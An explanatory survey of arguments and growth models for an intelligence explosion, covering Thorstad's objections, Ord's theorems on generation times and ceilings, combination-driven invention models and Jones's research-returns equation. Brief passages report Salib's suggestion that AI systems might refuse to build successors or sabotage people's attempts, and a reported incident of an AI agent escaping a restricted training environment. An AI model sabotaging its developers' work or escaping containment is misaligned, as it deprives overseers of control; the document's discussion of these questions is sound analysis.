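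Whether gains in intelligence are proportional also depends on the scale. If three machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, each scores ten times higher than the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2 and 3, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50%. Chalmers notes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, so he restricts it to measures that match intuition. But people have little intuition about what it means to be exactly 10% more intelligent. He also suggests replacing intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming, that helps to build systems with more of the same ability. This is easier to measure, but an explosion in programming ability matters only to the extent that other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, grow along with it.

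### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect their intelligence to then grow at an accelerating rate by several orders of magnitude.

One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies obtained more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad attributes such declines to the problems rather than the researchers. Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, so replacing people with machines would not prevent the decline.

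In self-improvement, however, the available research effort also grows. At one doubling every two years, an eighteenfold rise in research effort over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the effort available, as it might when the product is itself a researcher, the doublings would have sped up. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the effort that machines supply, and finding out whether it does requires measuring the returns to research. Thorstad himself notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

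Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from faster hardware, but it is weaker as evidence about intelligence because it again depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible metric that grows exponentially. METR's measure of task length is a reasonable candidate, though it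 may not capture intelligence.

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research would face this limit if machines could write code instantly but still had to wait for new chip factories and power stations. Thorstad is right that the growth rate would eventually stop rising, but it could rise up to tenfold first, and a decade of research in a year would still be dramatic. Machines might also speed up the slow part, or find methods that need less of it.

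Thorstad also argues that physical limits will rule out many ways of improving machines. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers force too much energy through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Hardly anyone disputes that machine intelligence has a limit, so the disagreement is over how high it is. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought people close to it. This is plausible, but it shows only that there is room for improvement above the human level, and gives no reason to think that machines could improve that far quickly.

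The most damaging objection is to the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person: Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability let him design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that proportional gains continue through many generations. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both replies seem correct, and they leave the thesis unsupported but not refuted.

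Thorstad is less convincing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calculates how fast intelligence grows by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence I and recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which leads to a finite-time singularity. Bostrom assumed that research effort stayed constant and inferred from the regular doubling of computing capacity that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad points out that effort rose eighteenfold and concludes that recalcitrance increased.

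But the eighteenfold rise was in the effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort per unit. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance is therefore roughly right for transistors, but Thorstad's earlier objection that transistor counts do not measure intelligence still stands.

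Thorstad also holds that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. This is fair for the version he attacks, in which machines become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Less evidence would be needed for the less extraordinary claim that a shorter explosion would make AI research ten times faster and then run into a bottleneck.

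### What could stop the process anyway

Even if all of Chalmers's premises are true, superintelligence follows only if there are no defeaters, which he defines as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because saying that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it would be trivial. A low ceiling on intelligence, for instance, is not a defeater, because it would make one of the premises false.

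Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, meaning that people or machines could build a successor but do not want to, or somebody stops them. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle to a singularity. He mentioned that machines might be intelligent enough to realise that creating successors was not in their interests.

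The legal scholar Peter Salib develops this possibility in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People have reason to worry about a machine that is more capable than they are and has different goals, and Salib argues that a machine would have the same reason to worry about its successor. Suppose engineers reward a machine for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because bending earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. By the first machine's standards, the successor is a failure and a dangerous competitor for metal. The first machine could copy the reward but not its own goal, because training had spread that goal across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

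Whether a machine would stop for this reason depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the danger, improve itself, and pass its goals on to a successor. In three of the six possible orders, the machine improves itself as far as it can without pausing. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and passing on goals hardest, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen set of goals reliably. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

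The essay *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* defends the more common view that machines able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib shows that this reasoning is incomplete, since a smarter successor helps only if it keeps the same goal. But he assumes that the machine has stable goals, protects them and decides for itself whether to build a successor. At present, companies make that decision. If one model refused to help build the next, its developer could retrain it or use another, so competition would favour models that cooperate. Salib accepts that people might push AI past the human level themselves, although he suggests that machines could sabotage the attempt.

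People may also choose to hold the process back. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

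The proposal would delay an explosion more than prevent one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the proposal, calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Each new generation would have to wait for safeguards, so the time between generations could no longer shrink freely.

It is also unclear whether the limits would hold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competition makes limits harder to maintain. When Chalmers discussed the singularity at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not prevent the creation of such AI, because a foreign power might then create it first. OpenAI presents shared rules as a way to keep cautious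 companies from falling behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI also reported pausing work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. One company can evidently interrupt the loop for a while, but that does not show that all of them would.

### What the "self" in self-improvement includes

Good and Salib both imagine a single machine that designs its own successor. Current AI development looks different, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An automated loop needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. In programming and mathematics a computer can often check the answer, and Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in those fields to training with such checks. Nobody has a comparable check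 for choosing a good research question or recognising that an approach has failed. He compares a loop without outside correction to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise.

The comparison probably overstates the problem, because developers can test a good deal of AI research automatically, for example by checking whether a new training method produces a model with higher test scores. But the tests may not measure some abilities that matter for designing the next model, in which case the models could keep scoring higher without contributing any more to the research.

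Salvaggio adds that where we draw a system's boundary affects what we think it can do. The model alone does not yet improve itself in Good's sense, because people still choose its training goals and pay for its chips. If the system is the whole company, the proportionality thesis must hold for the company as a designer. A 10% better model would have to make the whole company at least 10% better at designing models, even though its human researchers are no more intelligent and chips arrive only as fast as factories can make them.

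If the system also includes the chip factories and the rest of the economy, its self-improvement depends on plants and power stations that take years to build. Widening the boundary makes it easier to say that the system improves itself but harder to show that it does so explosively. Good's argument applies directly only to the narrowest case, in which a machine does all the work of designing its successor. It applies better to a company as its machines take over more of that work.

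Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, look for an onset threshold within the narrow case. They start from von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann argued that an automaton below a "critical size" of complexity can make only simpler ones. Above that size, it can make automata more complex than itself, and the process "can become explosive". Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann lacks this kind of mechanism, though von Neumann's work on automata was about machines and organisms rather than human history.

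In von Neumann's design, a self-reproducing automaton needs a description of itself and the machinery to act on it. Zhang and colleagues infer by analogy that a language model needs introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate its own operations and use the result to choose modifications. They suggest that a model with enough introspection may keep improving itself without outside help, while below that threshold self-improvement may stall, degrade or depend on people. They find only partial introspection in current models.

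Their mathematics does not show that improvement compounds above the threshold. They construct a program that simulates itself, using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene which guarantees that some programs can obtain and use their own code. They also prove that improvement is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can determine in every case whether a modification is an improvement. They call introspection only "a candidate necessary condition". A compiler can process its own complete code, but it stops improving after one pass.

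The threshold also depends on what counts as the system. A company has a complete copy of its model's code and parameters and can change any of them, even though nobody fully understands what they do. A model's lack of introspection may therefore limit what it can do alone without limiting what it and the company can do together.

Good's argument shows only that machines will far surpass people if they can do all the work of designing their successors, if each gain in ability brings at least a proportional gain in the next generation over a long enough range, and if nothing stops them. They will do so explosively if the time between generations also shrinks. The definition of intelligence guarantees none of these conditions, so an intelligence explosion is not inevitable. It may still be likely, but its likelihood depends above all on how much further research each gain in ability makes possible,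 which has to be measured.

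## The mathematics of runaway, steady and saturating feedback

If we knew exactly how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next, we could write the growth of a technical system as dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the yearly gain at each level of capability A, and work out where the growth leads. The equation used so far, dA/dt = kA^p, is one such rule. Under it, A reaches infinity at a finite date if p is above 1, but never does if p is 1 or below. The division is less clear under other rules, and it changes again when the model includes the delay in the feedback.

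### When growth reaches infinity

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) found by trial how little feedback a singularity needs. He modelled computers that produce the knowledge used to make computers faster. In his first version, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. While a constant number of people do the research, knowledge grows steadily and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers do the research instead, speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

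Moravec thought this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened the link between knowledge and speed. He was surprised that a singularity still occurred when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, though not when speed grew in proportion to knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that power-law growth produces a singularity for any exponent above 1. The date recedes as the exponent approaches 1. At the initial growth rate of 35% a year used earlier, an exponent of 2 puts the singularity 2.9 years away, 1.1 puts it 29 years away and 1.01 puts it 286 years away. When the exponent is only slightly above 1, growth stays close to exponential for a long time. After ten years, the curve with exponent 1.01 reaches 35 times its starting value, and the ordinary exponential reaches 33 times.

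The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a test for any growth rule dA/dt = f(A), where A is the system's level. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth, so adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). If f stays above zero, the system passes every level before some fixed date, which is a finite-time singularity, exactly when this integral is finite. The condition on f is needed because a system that stops growing at some level never gets past it.

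The test is easier to picture using doubling times. Each doubling of A takes the same time under f = kA, and half as long as the previous one under f = kA². The rule f = kA log A lies between the two. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes 24 months, the next three take about 14, 10 and 8 months. The times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, like the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ....

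A system that follows this last rule grows double-exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. In the example, A is squared every two years, so it rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over the first eight years. Like the curve that Kurzweil expects, this growth is super-exponential but finite at every date. Power-law models exclude this possibility because all their super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Moravec identified this intermediate case in 2003 and found that squaring the logarithm in the growth rule is enough to bring the singularity back.

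Ord takes A log A seriously because its two factors can have different sources. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from each other. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. But he admits that this possibility is narrow, since duplicated work or ideas that become harder to find could easily push growth below A log A.

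Kurzweil defended the same rule by arguing that a network's value to each user grows as the logarithm of its size. The equations for his law of accelerating returns produce double-exponential growth in a different way. In them, knowledge speeds up its own growth, while computing resources grow exponentially independently of knowledge. Sandberg asks why greater knowledge would not also increase those resources. If they grew as any positive power of knowledge, the equations would have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's forecast therefore stays finite partly because his equations omit this feedback, which he would presumably accept.

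For a real system, the difference between infinite and double-exponential growth matters less than it seems. The number that is squared every two years exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe within 17 years, so no physical quantity could follow that curve for long either. The distinction does affect forecasting, because only a hyperbola has a date by which growth must depart from it.

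### Invention by combination

Moravec's worry about obsolete knowledge is the main subject of the model of a whole society's inventions in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016). The model starts from the idea, familiar from Ellul, that people make new inventions by combining old ones. If all pairs of inventions are equally likely to combine, this gives the growth equation with p = 2, which has a finite-time singularity.

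They then let each new invention combine k earlier ones instead of two, and make inventors less likely to use an invention as it ages. An invention's age is the number of inventions made since, not the number of years.

In one version, the chance that inventors use an invention falls as a power of its age, with an exponent γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A larger γ means faster ageing, but no invention ever drops out completely. The growth exponent then works out as

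p = k(1 − γ)

and there is a singularity only if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.6, combining two inventions at a time gives p = 0.8, which is the slow curve in the earlier table. Combining three gives p = 1.2, the hyperbolic curve. Faster ageing can cancel the effect of richer combination, and the outcome depends on which of the two is stronger.

In the other version, the chance falls exponentially with an invention's age, so inventions beyond a certain age are effectively lost. This version has no singularity for any k. Inventors always draw on roughly the same number of recent inventions, and in the long run they produce a constant number of new ones per year. Solé and colleagues call the growing store of forgotten inventions a "black hole".

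Their numerical example shows how misleading the early part of such a curve can be. It starts with 5,000 inventions, and the usefulness of each fades over about half a million newer ones. At first almost nothing is obsolete, and growth closely follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity in year 250. The full equation gives about 144,000 inventions for that year, with the percentage growth rate still rising. That rate starts at 0.4% a year, peaks at about 16% around year 262 and then falls for good, while the number of new inventions per year levels off at 200,000. The curve has no singularity, but because the yearly gain never declines, it also has no ceiling or inflection point.

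The result depends heavily on measuring age in later inventions. This makes each invention obsolete sooner when people invent faster, so the brake tightens as growth speeds up. Suppose that inventions instead went out of use at a fixed rate δ (delta) per year. The stock of usable inventions M would then follow

dM/dt = μM² − δM

where μ (mu) is the rate at which pairs combine. The two terms balance when M equals δ/μ. A society with fewer usable inventions than that loses them faster than it replaces them, and the stock shrinks towards zero. With more, the stock grows to infinity in finite time.

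The equation therefore includes an onset threshold and regression, which the simple growth curves lacked. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) studies a similar random process, in which items combine and also disappear. The process can start very slowly for a long time and then suddenly explode, and the paper calculates how long it is expected to last before dying out.

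Sandberg describes an equation of a similar form for the growth of cities. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per head, which supplies the explosive term, and the upkeep of what a city has already built takes the place of obsolescence. The model's creators expect a city to run short of resources before it can reach the singularity, and then to shrink unless some innovation lifts the limit. Each such innovation lets the city grow larger and faster, so avoiding collapse requires major innovations at ever shorter intervals.

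### A singularity from AI self-improvement

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives a singularity from AI alone, without modeling the wider economy. In the model, AI capability A grows exponentially while people do the engineering, doubling every 18 months. Once AI is as capable as its engineers, it replaces them, and its relative growth rate becomes proportional to A, so dA/dt = kA².

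To date the singularity, Kendiukhov uses computing power as a crude measure of intelligence and estimates that humans were about 100 times ahead of AI in 2019. At the assumed pace, AI needs ten years to catch up. The hyperbola then reaches infinity in just over two more years, which puts the singularity around 2031. The date depends only weakly on the estimate of human intelligence, because AI approaches that level exponentially. If humans were 1,000 times ahead, the singularity would come only five years later.

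That stability holds only if the squared term is right. Kendiukhov's equation has the same form as the combination model before Solé and colleagues add ageing. Neither includes a term that makes past progress less able to produce further progress. In Kendiukhov's model, doubling A doubles the percentage growth rate, whether the system has just overtaken its engineers or is already a billion times beyond them. This assumption produces the singularity. When Kendiukhov makes this rate depend on the logarithm of capability instead, growth is double-exponential and there is no singularity.

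Literal ageing may be a poor description of AI research, because a company can discard an old model and still keep the methods its researchers discovered with it. A more plausible reason for progress to slow is that good ideas become harder to find, as Thorstad argues. This would have a similar effect on the exponent, but whether it would bring p down to 1 depends on the returns to research.

### Feedback that goes round in steps

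All these equations assume that a gain in capability immediately speeds up the next gain. In practice, developers have to finish training a model before it can do research, and engineers have to build a faster chip before anyone can design with it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it.

If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible no matter how much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model's capability is the square of the last one's. The same rule applied in continuous time would give a singularity, but in yearly steps it gives double-exponential growth, from 2 to 4, 16 and 256.

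When generation times can vary, Ord proves that a finite-time singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added up over infinitely many rounds, have a finite total.
2. The gains in capability, added up over the same rounds, exceed every finite amount.

If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many rounds before any date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many rounds. So A can grow without bound in finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. These conditions are also sufficient, because all the rounds then finish within a finite time, and their gains carry A past every level before that time is up.

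Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord shows how sharp the division is by comparing two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so there is no singularity despite the enormous gains. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years and the total gain has no limit, so A reaches infinity at the end of that time.

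But the second loop grows very slowly for most of its run, gaining about 69 units in the first 50 years and 225 in the first 90, whereas the ordinary exponential used earlier passes 36,000 in 30 years. Very fast growth therefore does not require a mathematical singularity, and a process that has one may grow slowly until shortly before the end. The loop is also physically absurd, because by year 50 a single round would have to take less than a billionth of a trillionth of a second.

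The theorem also shows why falling doubling times can mislead. Take the company whose yearly models go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to six, three and then one and a half. Capability still doesn't reach infinity in finite time, because every generation takes a year. Someone who saw only the averages might add up 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on and wrongly expect infinity after two years, because that sum counts each doubling time once, although each applies to twice as many doublings as the last.

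### Solomonoff's model, with and without a floor

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out one of the earliest models in which AI speeds up its own development. The model describes a community of human and machine computer scientists. Investors spend a constant amount each year on more machines, and the computing power a dollar buys grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Neither process alone would cause runaway growth, but together they make the community grow at a rate that depends on the square of its size.

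In Solomonoff's equations, a large cut in spending delays infinite growth by a much smaller factor. If investors spend enough each year to buy, at the initial price, machines equal to the whole human community, the equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff didn't believe growth would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid nearby, and he predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11-year case.

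Ord uses a simplified version of the model in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes 24 months, speed becomes infinite at month 48, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Both of Ord's conditions hold, so the singularity still occurs when growth happens in steps rather than continuously.

Now suppose that no round can take less than one month, perhaps because engineers cannot build and test anything faster.

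| Doublings completed | Level (start = 1) | Month, no floor | Month, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about a million | 47.99995 | 61.5 |

At month 46.5 the system has reached 32 times its starting level. Without the floor, the next doubling would take three weeks. With it, that doubling and every later one take a month, so growth is exponential from here on. At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, the system with a floor is at 64 times its starting level.

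A floor of one month removes the singularity, but the system still grows more than four-thousandfold every year. A higher floor makes growth much slower. With a floor of three months, the system would reach 16 times its starting level at month 45 and then grow sixteenfold a year.

The simplified model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. With transistors, the research required rose by about 14% per doubling. If that continued while each doubling of speed also doubled the pace of research, each interval would be 43% shorter than the last, instead of 50%, and the singularity would still occur, but at about month 56 instead of month 48. It would not occur if each generation took some minimum time, however short.

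Ord considers a minimum loop time very likely. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds. But this leaves the model unchanged, so he expects the gains to run out quickly. Improving pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. Replacing the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. AI might shorten each loop considerably, but presumably not to zero.

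With a floor, the kind of growth depends on how much each round improves capability. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential, as in the table. If the factor itself rises with every round, growth stays super-exponential but can no longer reach infinity in finite time.

### Four phases and three turning points

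Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round of self-improvement would multiply capability by a roughly constant factor. On that assumption, he says, an intelligence explosion would pass through four phases.

| Phase | Shape of growth | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. People do the research | Exponential at human speed | AI starts to shorten the generation time |
| 1. AI takes over the research | Super-exponential | The generation time nears its minimum |
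| 2. AI does all the research | Exponential at machine speed | Capability nears a ceiling |
| 3. Saturation | Passes its inflection point and levels off | Nothing further in the model |

The boundary between phases 0 and 1 is the onset threshold, provided that the growth rate rises because of AI's own contribution and not because of a growing research budget.

The boundary between phases 1 and 2 comes closest to a finite-time singularity. A hyperbola fitted to phase 1 would reach infinite capability at a finite date, but the real system leaves that curve at this boundary. According to Johansen and Sornette, a singularity in a model foreshadows this kind of regime change. The intelligence explosion ends here because the growth rate stops rising. It would hardly feel like an ending to people at the time, since the growth rate is at its highest and yearly gains are still increasing.

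The change would also give some warning. Ord notes that towards the end of phase 1 the growth rate still rises, but by less each year. The growth rate follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point long before the capability curve's.

Phase 3 begins shortly before the inflection point of capability, when growth visibly drops below an exponential. If the system with the one-month floor has a ceiling at a million times its starting level and slows down logistically, its explosion ends at month 46.5, its inflection point comes around month 61, and it reaches nine tenths of the ceiling by month 65. The S-curve accelerates through phases 0, 1 and 2 and the beginning of phase 3, but only phase 1 is an intelligence explosion.

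If the factor per round varied, some of these boundaries would move or disappear. A ceiling that took effect during phase 1 would prevent the exponential growth at machine speed. The four phases are best read as one consistent scenario, and the floor on generation time is better supported than the constant factor.

### Where a ceiling might lie

Writers on intelligence explosions sometimes assume that the process would stop only at perfect intelligence. Ord lists several ceilings that it might hit earlier.

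The highest limit is that of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game if its opponent had a large enough advantage, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Available resources may impose a lower limit. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion to others would be slow, so an intelligence that needed the energy of many stars would be a long way off.

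Particular technologies have even lower limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially knowledge that people have never put into words. The AI that starts the process may also have weaknesses that keep its successors from improving much.

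Better technology could lift some of these ceilings, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, but any set by physics would be permanent. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels. Nobody can work out what an AI could do after an explosion just by assuming that it knows everything and never makes a mistake.

Ord adds a ceiling to the equation by subtracting a second term, giving dA/dt = f(A) − g(A). At first g is negligible, but it grows until it equals f, at which point growth stops. It could represent a shortage of remaining improvements, or the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complicated system. In the second case, the system would level off while much better designs were still possible.

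Physical limits can also act on the speed of growth. A cap on the yearly gain makes growth linear, as in the combination model with exponential ageing. A cap on the percentage rate, such as the one set by a minimum generation time, makes growth exponential. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) applies an integral test like Ord's to such limits. It finds no singularity if two conditions both hold: heat and communication limits keep the resources for improvement growing slower than exponentially, and improvement responds less than proportionally to intelligence at high levels.

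None of Ord's phases includes a decline. Sandberg describes a model of a whole society, by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, in which a decline is possible because the model adds non-renewable resources to population and technology. All versions begin with hyperbolic growth, but what follows depends on when the society learns to recycle those resources. If they run low first, population levels off and probably falls. Otherwise, the hyperbolic growth continues until some other limit takes effect.

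### Infinities that come from the measure

Some measures of a real system can reach infinity, contrary to the assumption so far, even if the system improves at a constant pace. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and engineers reduce the failure rate by two percentage points a year. The failure rate falls from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4%, 2% and 0%, while the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and infinity. The number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity after five years.

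Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates. The equations for a black hole that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 contain an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in other coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains in every coordinate system. But the event horizon is still a point of no return, so an infinity that comes only from the measure may coincide with something important. A machine that never failed at surgery would matter a great deal, even if its success rate had risen only from 98% to 100%.

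METR's measure of task length, the time horizon, can have the same problem. A system with an infinite time horizon could reliably do tasks of the tested kinds at any length, but if those tasks did not require fast learning or creativity, it might still lack both. Ord also doubts that a rising time horizon would shorten generation times much, because it measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

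Changing to a logarithmic scale can make acceleration disappear, as it did in Chalmers's argument, but it does not change whether a singularity occurs, because if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. Two measures can differ on whether a singularity occurs only when one has a maximum and the other does not, as with the success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, and the number of tasks per failure, which can grow without limit.

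### Why early data cannot settle the outcome

Ord's conditions refer to infinitely many rounds or to every level of capability up to infinity, while measurements cover only a limited range. A system with weak returns now could explode later if its returns improved, and one that is accelerating now could stop. The system with a one-month floor matches the one without until month 46.5, so no earlier measurement of capability could distinguish them. Even a steadily rising growth rate does not guarantee that capability will reach infinity in finite time. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but capability would remain finite in every month.

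The combination model shows what can go wrong. In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) fitted a hyperbola to the number of US patents since 1980 and found a singularity in 2027. They also divided the patent record since 1835 into three periods and found a different growth exponent in each: about 1 during the industrial revolution, about 0.5 in the long period that followed, and about 2 from 1980 on. A forecaster using the middle period would have predicted that percentage growth would keep slowing. Solé and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of period was difficult and that changes at the patent office had affected the figures. The later version of the paper, published in 2016, contains neither the fit nor the date.

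Random fluctuations make it even harder to tell which kind of growth is occurring. Kendiukhov added them to the model of AI self-improvement and simulated it repeatedly. One system that exploded after 25 periods without noise took anywhere from 25 to 200 periods with it, and in some runs it had not exploded when the simulation ended. Large fluctuations also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. A record of exponential progress in AI could therefore come from steady growth, a feedback loop that is still weak, or hyperbolic growth hidden by noise.

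Ord thinks measurements can still provide some evidence about whether an explosion will occur. He counts a percentage growth rate that rises with capability as some evidence for an explosion, and a falling rate as some evidence against. He would also look at whether that relationship is itself changing, and at how far and how fast developers can reduce the generation time. The last is probably the most informative, because engineers can often estimate, before capability data show any slowdown, how long a training run or a chip factory must take. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later stage in which models learn from automatically checked answers.

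## Economic models of AI that does AI research

AI research can enter a runaway feedback loop only if each improvement enables enough further research to produce the next. Economists have long studied how much research it takes to produce an improvement. Most of their models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth driven by new ideas.

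### Jones's equation

Let A be the level of a technology and R the research effort per year. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = cR^λ A^(1−β)

where c only sets the pace. For AI, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take A to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If engineers can train an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, which is about a 2.5-fold gain every year.

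The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because many of them pursue the same ideas. The other parameter, β (beta), describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, that percentage halves each time the technology doubles.

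With a fixed number of researchers, this is the familiar growth equation with p = 1 − β, so percentage growth slows whenever β is positive. Keeping it steady takes more and more research. Each doubling of research effort keeps growth steady through r doublings of the technology, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

Ideas do seem to get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied a range of industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and Cunningham and colleagues report that the exponent on A is well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites also comes from the Bloom study.

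Returns can be high even when ideas are getting harder to find. The amount of chip research took about ten years to double, and in that time the number of transistors on a chip doubled five times, so r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research, was about 5.

### When software does the research

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, Z. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R = ZA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

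dA/dt = c(ZA)^λ A^(1−β) = cZ^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is now p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, that is, when r > 1. Automation adds λ to the exponent because better software now increases the number of researchers as well as making the problems harder.

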